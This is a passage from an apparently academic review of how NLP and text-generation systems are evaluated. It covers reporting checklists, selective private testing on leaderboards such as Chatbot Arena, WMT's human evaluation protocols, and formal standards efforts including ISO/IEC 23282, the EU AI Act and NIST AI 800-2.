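Even a careful description can be ambiguous to someone who wasn't involved in the evaluation. Belz and colleagues suggest asking a person outside the team to fill in the datasheet from the paper and noting where they get stuck. This adds work, but far less than a full reproduction study.

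### A minimum reporting list

Each entry responds to a failure that researchers met when they tried to repeat or check published work. Some apply only to human evaluations.

| What to report | The failure behind it |
|---|---|
| The version of the data, its preparation and the split | One study traced 80% of failed attempts to missing information about datasets |
| The code, with all settings and software versions | A rebuilt parser made 11% more errors until its creator helped |
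| The exact metric and the software that computed it | Authors of 19.6% of the submissions without code also said they had not explained their metrics |
| Whether a score is the best run, an average or a single run | Repeats gave worse scores more often than better ones |
| The model version and date of access, for a commercial model | Authors warned that results might change when the company changed its service |
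| Every output that people judged, and the instructions and interface they saw | Sixteen authors could not send ReproHum the outputs or the interface |
| The number and type of raters, and the number of judgements from each | The number of raters was unclear in 59 of 116 papers |
| The order in which raters saw the items, with the script that set it | A team believed it had randomised the order but had not |
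| The rules for excluding raters and combining their ratings | Some authors could not describe their attention checks, and others had relied on a preferred rater |
| The score or rating for each item, with the script that produces the published figures | Published figures contained mistakes |
| The main conclusions, worded so that a repeat could contradict them | Four teams found similar deviations but disagreed about whether the repeat had failed |
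| A permanent archive that doesn't depend on one person | Authors changed jobs and nobody kept the files |

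## Why inconsistent practices last

Stating a metric's settings or a model's version takes one line, and critics have asked for such details for years. Habit, cost, self-interest and the pace of change probably all help explain why papers still omit them, but each explains different failures. There are also good reasons for some of the variation in evaluation practice.

### Habit and the demands of reviewers

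Habit makes evaluations more alike to some extent. Reiter (2026) recalls in *NLG Evaluation* that by 2010 the field expected translation papers to use BLEU and summarisation papers to use ROUGE. But a reviewer who expects a BLEU score may not ask how the authors computed it.

Papers seldom explain their choice of metric, so Zhou, Daumé and colleagues (2022) asked practitioners about theirs. For *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation*, they interviewed 18 people who study, build or evaluate NLG systems, then surveyed 61.

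| Survey answer | Academics | Others | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluates partly to report results in a paper | 90% | 63% | 77% |
| Ranks existing standards and practices among the top three considerations | 67% | 43% | 55% |
| Ranks the availability of data and metrics among the top three | 45% | 26% | 36% |
| Ranks performance in deployed systems among the top three | 12% | 46% | 29% |

With only about 30 people in each group, the gaps in the middle two rows could be due to chance. The last gap is less likely to be, and it suggests that academics mostly design evaluations for other researchers to read.

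Of the practitioners surveyed, 54% also agreed that it is good practice to use as many automatic metrics as possible, although only 50% considered such metrics reliable. One interviewee described adding each new metric to the team's existing suite. Zhou and colleagues call this the "kitchen sink" approach, and suggest that authors use it partly to compare their systems with older ones that have only the older scores. This would help explain why old metrics persist alongside new ones.

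Some of the variation never appears in papers. In the survey, 77% of practitioners said they always or often read outputs themselves, but only 38% of those usually followed a formal method. More people trusted this kind of inspection (71%) than crowdsourced ratings (56%). Teams may therefore choose between versions of a system based on informal impressions they don't describe.

Reviewers may reinforce these habits. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 NLP researchers, who said that benchmark gains are the only results reviewers accept without further justification. Older interviewees remembered a community small enough for researchers to judge work partly through personal contacts. The number of people publishing at ACL venues grew from 715 in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022, and strangers can compare benchmark scores quickly. Reiter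 adds that reviewers often show little interest in experimental rigour, which encourages "quick and dirty" evaluations.

Both interview studies recruited partly through participants' own contacts, and neither compared the interviewees' accounts with actual reviews. The interviews are good evidence of what authors think reviewers want, but weaker evidence of reviewers' actual preferences. Even if authors are wrong about reviewers, their beliefs may be enough to shape how they evaluate their work.

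### Cost

In an error analysis, researchers sort the mistakes in a system's outputs into categories. Few NLG papers include one. An earlier survey found error analyses in about 11% of INLG papers from 2010, 2015 and 2020, and Gehrmann and colleagues found them in about 23% of their 2021 sample.

To find out why, van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues (2023), in *Barriers and enabling factors for error analysis in NLG research*, surveyed 72 people. About 32 of them answered the questions on what would make them more likely to carry out an error analysis:

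| What would help | Agreed | Agreed strongly |
|---|---|---|
| More time | 26 of 32 | 16 |
| More money | 24 of 32 | 15 |
| More attention from reviewers | 24 of 32 | 15 |
| An existing list of error types | 23 of 32 | 12 |
| More collaborators | 22 of 32 | 12 |
| Dedicated annotation tools | 20 of 32 | 10 |
| An available pool of annotators | 20 of 32 | 7 |
| A template for crowdsourcing | 19 of 32 | 8 |
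| A higher page limit | 16 of 31 | 4 |

Reviewers' attention and money had equal support as explanations for why inconsistent practices last, so it is hard to separate the effect of cost from that of reward. Researchers tend to find time for work that gets a paper accepted, and *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it* (2021) points out that authors understandably skip a laborious analysis when papers are accepted without one. Page limits had the least support, so allowing longer papers would probably change little on its own.

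The survey's respondents were volunteers, and people who care about error analysis were more likely to take part. Van Miltenburg and colleagues, who ran the survey, also favour error analysis and wrote the list of barriers. The survey shows that these barriers stop some researchers, but it doesn't show how many.

The effort required for error analysis and the inconsistency of its methods can also reinforce each other. Without a shared list of error types, each team has to develop its own, which takes time and makes the results harder to compare. The analysis is then less useful to other researchers, so fewer teams do it. Gehrmann and colleagues describe a similar cycle for metrics. Developing better ones requires system outputs and many human ratings, which are scarce as long as most papers keep using the old metrics.

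Limited time and money are a convincing explanation for missing error analyses and small human evaluations, but they can't explain why someone who has already computed a ROUGE score doesn't name the software they used.

### Choosing the test for one's own system

Outside shared tasks, the developers of a new system usually choose the data, the metrics and the systems to compare it with, and they have an interest in the result. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found 190 different benchmarks in 61 documents that major developers released about their models between 2022 and 2025. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) covers 23 recent model releases, of which 35% reported no multilingual dataset. This variation makes it easy for developers to select flattering results, but doesn't prove that they did. A developer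 may never have run the missing tests, or may have built its model for other purposes.

Chatbot Arena provides more direct evidence because traces of unpublished tests are visible there. On this public leaderboard, users enter a prompt, see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores that account for each opponent's strength. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected these comparisons from January to March 2025 and identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before it released Llama 4. A developer could test several versions and publish a score only for the one it preferred.

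The highest of several scores tends to be too high, even if the versions are identical. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is only noise. That is correct, but a developer who can keep the higher score benefits from the noise. Each interval extended about 20 points either way. If a developer tested 27 identical copies with independent errors of that size, the best score would on average be a little over 20 points too high.

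LMArena has a better reply, which is that votes keep arriving after a model's release. These new votes had no part in the selection, so the bias fades. LMArena puts it at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also objects, fairly, that a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions vary. (The paper itself describes the simulated gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.)

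Choosing the best of several versions that really differ gives a developer an advantage that new votes don't remove. Singh and colleagues submitted two variants of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059 with nine models between them, though luck may account for part of that gap. LMArena considers it good when testing helps a developer find its best model. This is good for the developer's users, but the leaderboard may then compare the best of 27 versions with a rival's only attempt, without any notice to readers.

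The two sides also disagree about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues saw no private models from academic labs and believe that only certain companies knew they could test many versions. LMArena responds that its policy has been public since March 2024 and that every developer may submit as many versions as capacity allows. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena has a reputation to protect. Both sides agree, however, that developers could test privately and that the leaderboard published results only for models that became public.

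Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score permanently and to limit private testing, for example to three versions at a time. For developers that test more than 10 models in parallel, LMArena instead promised to mark a score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes. The new votes address the luck involved in picking the highest-scoring version, but the scores of the discarded versions remain hidden.

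### Benchmarks that change before the rules settle

Some interviewees told Gururaja and colleagues that researchers spent about 20 years improving part-of-speech tagging, while models now "solve" many benchmarks within a few years or even months. Researchers have less time to agree on how to score a benchmark that is solved this quickly than one they work on for decades.

Akhtar and colleagues tried to measure how quickly benchmarks become saturated, meaning that the leading models score near the highest level anyone has reached and too close together for the benchmark to separate them. By their index, 29 of 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, including 42.9% of those under two years old.

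These figures depend heavily on the index's treatment of a test of *n* questions as if it had only √*n*, which is meant to stop very large tests from dominating. Suppose the best model scores 92% on 1,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 88%. The index counts this benchmark as highly saturated, although the gap is about three standard errors by the ordinary calculation. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions instead, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five, though their order was similar. They also observe that one benchmark may have several leaderboards, with different scoring rules or different prompts for the LLM judge, which is more telling about consistency.

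Models change quickly too. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine and law. They estimate that the typical paper tested a model well behind the best one available at the time, and that the gap is growing. They don't know why researchers chose those models. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave a test date, so they had to estimate most of the dates. Among full texts on models that can reason before answering, 21.2% reported whether reasoning was on.

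The pace of change is a good explanation for the lack of settled rules for testing agents or reasoning models. It is a much weaker explanation for why researchers still report BLEU and ROUGE inconsistently after using them for over 20 years.

### Which differences do harm

Some evaluations have to differ because the systems they test have different uses. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) cites practitioners who find standardised benchmarks "useless" for their own products. A test in English is little evidence of how well a system works for Yoruba speakers, and a list of translation errors won't fit a system that writes weather forecasts.

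As a rough rule, variation in evaluation is harmful when researchers use different procedures under the same name without disclosing it. It is legitimate when their evaluations address different questions and they state their procedures.

Reiter describes a 2026 study of health advice in which language models did well when researchers gave them a medical scenario directly or had a simulated user describe it. The models did much worse with real people, who often explained their problems in a confused way. Giving a model the scenario directly tests whether it can use the facts of a case, while the test with real people shows whether it can help someone who presents those facts badly, so the results don't conflict. Requiring all such studies to use one format would hide this difference.

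A second case involves two MMLU scores, which *GardenBench* (2026) cites as an example of outside testers reporting lower results than a model's creators. The testers got 65.22% and the paper on Google's Gemini models reported 71.8%, both under the label "5-shot". The inconsistency is harmful if either source left out the rest of its procedure. But even if both described it fully, someone could still mislead readers by copying the two numbers into a table under the same label. The procedure therefore has to accompany the score wherever it is reported, as the settings line from SacreBLEU does, and not only appear in the original paper.

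The third case is harder to judge because the same procedure can be legitimate for one comparison and misleading for another. Reiter (2025) reports that OpenAI altered SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems, when it tested its o1 model. An outside researcher got a much lower score. Reiter thinks the change might be defensible but says that it made comparison with other systems on the leaderboard meaningless. There can be good reasons to alter the benchmark, since Akhtar and colleagues cite a finding by OpenAI that some of the benchmark's tests reject correct solutions. A developer could fairly use an altered version to compare its own models, but it is misleading to place those scores beside scores from the original version.

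Some variation fits neither description, such as an openly stated difference in tokenisation between two translation papers. This difference misleads nobody but serves no purpose, so researchers could agree on one tokeniser without losing anything.

### What better reporting could change

Reporting rules would help most where authors copy a metric's name and leave out its settings, and less where they use an unsuitable metric because everyone else does. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) therefore asks authors to explain why a metric suits their study, and doesn't accept earlier use as a sufficient reason. It still tells them to report established metrics so that others can compare results.

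Reporting adds a little work and doesn't provide money for annotators, but it can save the next team effort. Some of van Miltenburg and colleagues' respondents said they lacked outputs from earlier systems to compare with their own. Published outputs and error categories would give them a starting point.

If developers had to disclose every private test, readers could take into account that the published results were selected. A leaderboard's operator can enforce disclosure because it has the test records. When a company runs its own tests, outsiders usually can't tell what it left out, and even with disclosure it can still choose benchmarks that favour its own models. This conflict of interest remains unless someone else chooses the test, as the organisers of shared tasks do.

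Reporting dates and model versions would prevent some misleading claims about current systems. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 publications, found that the newest model in each was typically about nine months old when the work appeared. It recommends presenting such results as measurements from a particular time and updating only the conclusions that depend on the latest models. Reporting these details cannot make a benchmark informative again once all the leading models get nearly the same score.

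## Attempts to set common standards

Competition organisers, volunteer researchers, government agencies and standards bodies have all tried to set a common evaluation practice for NLP, but they have different powers to get others to follow it.

| Route | Who decides | What it fixes | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared task, such as WMT | The organisers, every year | Test data, deadlines, human evaluation | That year's entrants |
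| Community benchmark, such as GEM | Researchers who volunteer | Datasets, documentation, scoring software | Only people who choose to use it |
| Government guidance, such as NIST AI 800-2 | An agency, after public comment | Recommended practices | Nobody |
| Formal standard, such as ISO/IEC 23282 | Experts working through national standards organisations | Definitions, methods, and what evaluators have to state | Anyone who claims to conform, or whose contract demands it |

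Rules for running benchmarks, such as OLMES and HELM, apply only to people who adopt them. Conferences have more power over authors because they can reject papers, but the main NLP conferences have mostly used that power to require a completed checklist.

### How WMT sets and changes its rules

WMT can standardise so much of its evaluation because its organisers prepare the test and arrange the judging. For 2025 they collected roughly 9,000 words per domain in each source language. To make the test harder, they used a model to estimate from the source text alone how difficult each document would be to translate, and kept the hardest news, speech and social media texts.

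Annotators used Error Span Annotation (ESA) for most language pairs, marking each major or minor error and then scoring the translation from 0 to 100. For the other two pairs, experts used a scheme called MQM, in which they also sort the errors into categories.

There were too many entries for people to judge them all, so Kocmi and colleagues used automatic metrics to choose which systems people would evaluate. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) had warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that the automatic ranking might favour systems that use a metric-like score to pick among their own candidate translations. The system at the top of the automatic ranking did rank lower in the human evaluation.

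For 2026, WMT dropped the preliminary ranking. The organisers planned to decide during the evaluation which outputs to send to annotators, so that people could judge nearly every system. They also planned to do without human references for many language pairs, and to encourage translators to produce the remaining references by correcting machine output. This saves money, but a corrected translation probably still resembles the original output, which could give the system that produced it an advantage in any metric based on references.

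The new human protocol is contrastive ESA, or cESA. Annotators see several translations of the same document side by side, mark the errors in each, and score each one in steps of five points, with a description of what each range of scores means. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, tested it before WMT adopted it, which is unusual care for a field where many teams invent a rating scheme for a single paper. Professional translators judged nine English–Japanese systems and a human translation, with one to four translations on the screen:

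| Translations shown | Seconds per segment | Average gap between annotators | Score, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Score, human translation | Score, Laniqo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 80.4 | 75.5 | 58.0 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 85.4 | 81.2 | 68.7 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 83.2 | 81.3 | 64.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 82.5 | 81.1 | 66.0 |

Showing annotators three translations instead of one cut annotation time by 31% and produced the highest agreement between annotators. The introduction to *Contrastive ESA* describes this as a saving over the older ESA, but the baseline of 77.8 seconds comes from the new protocol with a single translation. In a smaller test with other annotators, the single-translation version took longer than ESA (167 seconds against 151), though it improved agreement.

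cESA scores also depend on how many translations annotators see at once. Laniqo, the weakest system, gained over 10 points when annotators saw two translations instead of one, and the human translation moved from fifth place to third when they saw three. Some of this may be noise, but anyone who reports a cESA score should say how many translations the annotators saw.

WMT also tests metrics. In its 2026 task on automatic evaluation, entrants had to locate translation errors, predict the human cESA score and identify segments with no errors. Other teams wrote "challenge sets" of examples designed to fool the entrants' metrics. The task gives researchers yearly evidence about which metrics to trust, but only for language pairs with human ratings. The organisers removed English–Korean because they couldn't obtain any. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists a findings paper subtitled "Contrastive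 Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale" in the conference programme, so the main change went ahead.

### GEM and text generation

Natural language generation (NLG) covers many tasks, so one competition can't serve the whole field as WMT serves translation. GEM (Generation, Evaluation and Metrics) began in 2021 as a benchmark that its creators meant to keep updating. A large group of researchers, led by Sebastian Gehrmann, collected and documented datasets for tasks such as summarisation, dialogue and describing data in words, and provided common software for computing many metrics. GEM's second version, from 2022, covered 40 datasets in 51 languages.

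GEM does not rank systems by a single number. It is meant to help researchers compare results across datasets and metrics and find out where a system fails. This avoids the worst problems of leaderboards, but it also gives researchers less reason to take part, since they can't win first place. Schmidtová and colleagues still found many different metrics in NLG papers from 2023. GEM may have had some influence, but it did not produce a common practice within two years.

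### Aufrant's case for formal standards

In *Is NLP Ready for Standardization?*, Aufrant (2022) argues that the field's own remedies are a first step and that it also needs formal standards. One of the examples concerns a score that most researchers consider unambiguous, F1 for recognising names. Take the sentence "Marie Curie visited Paris yesterday", and suppose a system marks "Marie" as a person and "Paris yesterday" as a place:

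- If a name counts only when the system finds exactly the right words, both answers are wrong and F1 is 0.
- If the scorer checks the label of each word, three of the five are right and F1 is 60.
- If it ignores words that belong to no name, F1 is 67.

Experienced researchers know that they should use the strict version, but newcomers and companies may not.

Aufrant finds problems with each of the usual remedies. A shared scoring tool works only if people use it correctly, and the SacreBLEU survey by Marie and colleagues found that many don't. One team discovered that it had overstated its results by up to 0.8 F1 because the official script expected a different labelling format. The tool may also have a bug, which is hard to establish when the tool itself is the standard. Leaderboards test every system under the same conditions, but they reward systems for fitting one dataset and leave no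 room to ask whether that dataset suits the system. There are many guidelines for good practice, but researchers often ignore them, and companies ignore them even more.

A formal standard would define the metric in writing and provide a way to check whether a scoring program complies with it. Several programs could then implement the same definition, as several compilers can implement the same programming language.

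The best evidence that definitions matter comes from discourse parsing, the task of working out how the parts of a text relate. Papers published over several years had credited a new technique with reducing errors by 24% to 51%, depending on the metric. Morey and colleagues (2017) found that some teams had averaged scores over documents and others hadn't. With consistent averaging, errors fell by 11% and 16% on two metrics but rose by 15% and 53% on the other two.

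This example shows why a shared definition is needed, but a community can agree on one without ISO. Aufrant's own example of success is Universal Dependencies, a volunteer project that unified most of the competing schemes for annotating grammar, made results more comparable across languages and encouraged people to annotate dozens of new ones. The argument for formal standards is stronger outside research. If a contract requires an F1 of 60, the supplier in the example above passes under one definition and scores zero under another, and a court can't resolve the dispute by relying on what experienced researchers know.

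Aufrant concedes several risks. A standard could stop researchers from using better metrics or discourage them from looking for any. Some matters aren't ready for a standard because the science to support one doesn't exist yet. If researchers don't take part, committees may standardise too much or widen the gap between research and industry. Aufrant had served as the main contact for the European standards bodies' work on NLP, so wasn't a neutral observer, but the concessions make the argument more credible.

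### What ISO/IEC 23282 would require

The most relevant formal project is ISO/IEC 23282, *Evaluation methods for accurate natural language processing systems*. It covers how to measure the quality of a system's results and how to select, carry out and interpret an evaluation. It also sets requirements for computing the metrics and for the technical resources an evaluator uses.

A joint group from ISO/IEC's AI committee and ISO's language committee is writing a standard called *Evaluation methods for accurate natural language processing systems*. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are working on the same text so that it can also become a European standard, and BSI already lists it under a British number. Related projects cover the definitions of NLP tasks (ISO/IEC 23281) and the evaluation of classifiers (ISO/IEC 4213).

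The comment period on the committee draft closed on 13 December 2025. The text then became a draft international standard, which national bodies vote on and the public can comment on. DIN (2026), the German standards institute, took comments from 4 September to 4 November 2026, and SFS (2026), its Finnish counterpart, also stopped taking comments on 4 November. The drafters must address those comments before ISO and IEC can publish a final standard.

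According to the contents list that DIN published, the draft covers automatic metrics from F1 to BERTScore and COMET, human evaluation, and criteria for quality and errors. More than 60 pages give methods for individual tasks, from splitting text into words to lip-reading. The requirements on test data and computing resources take up about one page, which seems very little given how much data splits and contamination affect scores. No heading mentions LLM judges or significance tests, although broader headings, such as the one for learned metrics, could include LLM judges.

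Davenport (2025), in *Natural Language Processing, Standardisation, and the EU AI Act*, quotes part of an earlier draft. Davenport chairs the European working group responsible for the standard. Under that wording, anyone who uses BLEU has to state:

- the number of references
- whether capital letters count
- the tokenisation, which must be the same for the output and the reference
- any reduction of words to their stems or dictionary forms
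- whether rare words become a placeholder
- anything ignored, such as punctuation
- the longest word sequence counted
- the method of averaging over the dataset

The draft cites Post, and the list covers most of the differences that Post measured, but it omits smoothing and the software version, both of which appear in SacreBLEU's signature. It mostly requires evaluators to disclose their choices rather than make the same ones, so two papers could both conform and still report scores that aren't comparable.

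### The link to the EU AI Act

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk AI system to state its level of accuracy and the metrics used. The legal category of high-risk systems includes software for screening job applicants. Applying this requirement to a system that works with language therefore requires somebody to define "accuracy" for such a system.

Statistical accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, can rank a useless system above a useful one. Davenport shows this with two tests for a cancer that affects 1% of people. Among 10,000 people, a test that always answers "no cancer" makes 100 errors, while a test that finds every case but also flags 2% of healthy people makes 198. The European Commission has therefore asked for standards in which accuracy means a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for, with statistical accuracy as only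 one possible metric. Such standards require a list of tasks (23281) and suitable metrics for each (23282).

Davenport expects a separate standard on Article 13 to become a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU cites in its Official Journal. A company that follows the relevant clauses of such a standard is legally presumed to meet the matching duty. ISO/IEC 23282 would supply the metrics for language systems, but publishing it wouldn't by itself give anyone that presumption, and most research papers don't concern high-risk products.

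The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, before the standard was ready. An amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The drafters now have more time, but companies can also sell such systems for longer without stating their accuracy in an agreed way.

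### NIST's voluntary guidance

The American standards agency NIST chose a lighter approach. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft called AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft is for technical staff who evaluate language models and agents, whether they work for developers, buyers or outside testers. It has three parts:

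1. Defining the objectives of the evaluation and selecting benchmarks.
2. Implementing and running the evaluation.
3. Analysing and reporting the results.

The recommendations in NIST's draft follow the steps at which published evaluations tend to go wrong. Starting with the objective is sensible because teams often pick a benchmark first. The guidance is voluntary, and NIST wrote that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". It asked readers which of its recommendations were already established and which were still new. The draft covers only automated benchmarks, so it won't help someone design a human evaluation.

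The guidance may still spread through other organisations. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, mostly leaves agent testing out of its own document on automated evaluation and refers readers to AI 800-2 instead. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers responded to the consultation with their findings on whether agents are reliable. A buyer could also make the voluntary practices binding by writing them into a contract.

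### Freezing weak methods

Critics worry that a standard written now would preserve today's poor methods. Some of those methods are poor, including one in the draft of 23282. According to Davenport, the 2025 draft advised that BLEU scores above 40 usually indicate high-quality translations, that people usually don't perceive output scoring below 10 as translation, and that typical news scores fall between 30 and 45.

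Such thresholds are risky, because adding a second reference can by itself raise a score by three points and put a mediocre system above 40. The draft warns that scores are lower for languages with many word forms, but a company that wants to advertise its product will probably remember only the threshold.

The objection also assumes that a standard would make people keep using a weak method longer than they otherwise would. But BLEU became almost universal in translation papers without a formal standard, so habit alone can keep a method in use. Aufrant replies that a standard can describe the acceptable options, exclude those known to be bad, and require authors to say which one they used. Most standards bodies also revise or withdraw their standards every few years.

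Davenport's history of British seat belts shows how common standards can work. The first standard appeared in 1960, belts became compulsory in the front seats of new cars in 1966, and drivers had to wear them from 1983. The standard went through several revisions before an international regulation replaced it in 2002. The comparison with language processing is limited because an engineer can pull on a buckle with a known force and see whether it opens, but there is no equally direct test of whether a summary is good. The example therefore supports standards for definitions and calculations more than standards for judging quality.

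### One protocol for every task and language

In a draft about its measurement work, NIST doubts that anyone could develop a single meaningful metric or method for all of AI. Translation alone supports this doubt. For WMT's 2025 task, Kocmi and colleagues excluded English-to-Bhojpuri and English-to-Maasai from an automatic check of the human reference translations because nobody had established that the metrics work in those languages. If every translation paper had to report COMET, papers on Maasai would include scores that readers could not interpret.

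Even a simple task like identifying a text's language is hard to standardize. Davenport can distinguish English from French with five words, but needs far more to tell American English from British. A single sample length for all languages would be too strict for some pairs and useless for others. Davenport described the right test design as an open problem.

This is a good argument against a single universal protocol, but none of the current projects proposes one. ISO/IEC 23282 arranges its methods by task, and a shared vocabulary such as QCET leaves authors free to choose what they measure. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) illustrates a drawback of flexibility. It sets out four stages in which an organisation designs an assessment around its own goals. That suits a hospital choosing software for its own wards, but two hospitals that follow the framework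 faithfully may get results they can't compare.

### Training for the test

Once a test is fixed and important, developers have a reason to build systems that do well on it but not necessarily elsewhere. Davenport compares this with Dieselgate, the scandal in which cars were programmed to detect emissions tests and behave differently on the road.

Organisers can keep the same procedure and change the questions, as the machine translation conference WMT does every year. NIST has launched a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, although PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that it will begin with models that handle both images and text.

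Developers can still optimise for a known metric when the test questions are new. A standard that specifies a metric also needs a second check that is harder to optimise for, most obviously human judgement. Changing the texts also makes it harder to measure progress from year to year, unless the organisers run some older systems on the new test.

### Slow committees and industry influence

According to Aufrant, standards bodies take up to three years to produce some standards, partly because experts have to find a text that nobody objects to. DIN dates the start of the 23282 project to 2 February 2024, 33 months before the public comment period ended. LLM judges went from rare to common in NLG papers in about the same time. A committee working at that speed can't keep a list of recommended judges or prompts up to date.

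A common standard doesn't need to keep up with new methods if it sticks to matters that change slowly. The difference between counting correct words and counting correct names has been the same for decades, and so has the need to state a test's tokenisation. WMT's organisers can replace a human evaluation protocol in one year, so they are better placed to deal with methods that are still changing.

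The worry about industry influence arises because standards writers are volunteers. A large company can pay an employee to attend years of meetings, while a doctoral student usually can't spare the time. Participation is formally open through national organisations, and the STAND workshop, which Aufrant helped to organise, tried to bring academics into the process. SFS let anyone who registered read and comment on the draft of 23282, while DIN sold copies from €229.30. Although none of this shows that companies shaped the text in their favour, it does make it easier for them to try.

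Community evaluations can also have conflicts of interest. Kocmi, who led the 2025 WMT findings paper, works for the AI company Cohere. Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 took part as translation systems, and they were also the two LLM judges whose scores helped to decide which systems people would evaluate. Kocmi and colleagues disclosed this, combined the judges' scores with other metrics, and based the official ranking on human evaluation. They also released the translations and human judgements, so readers can check whether either company benefited.
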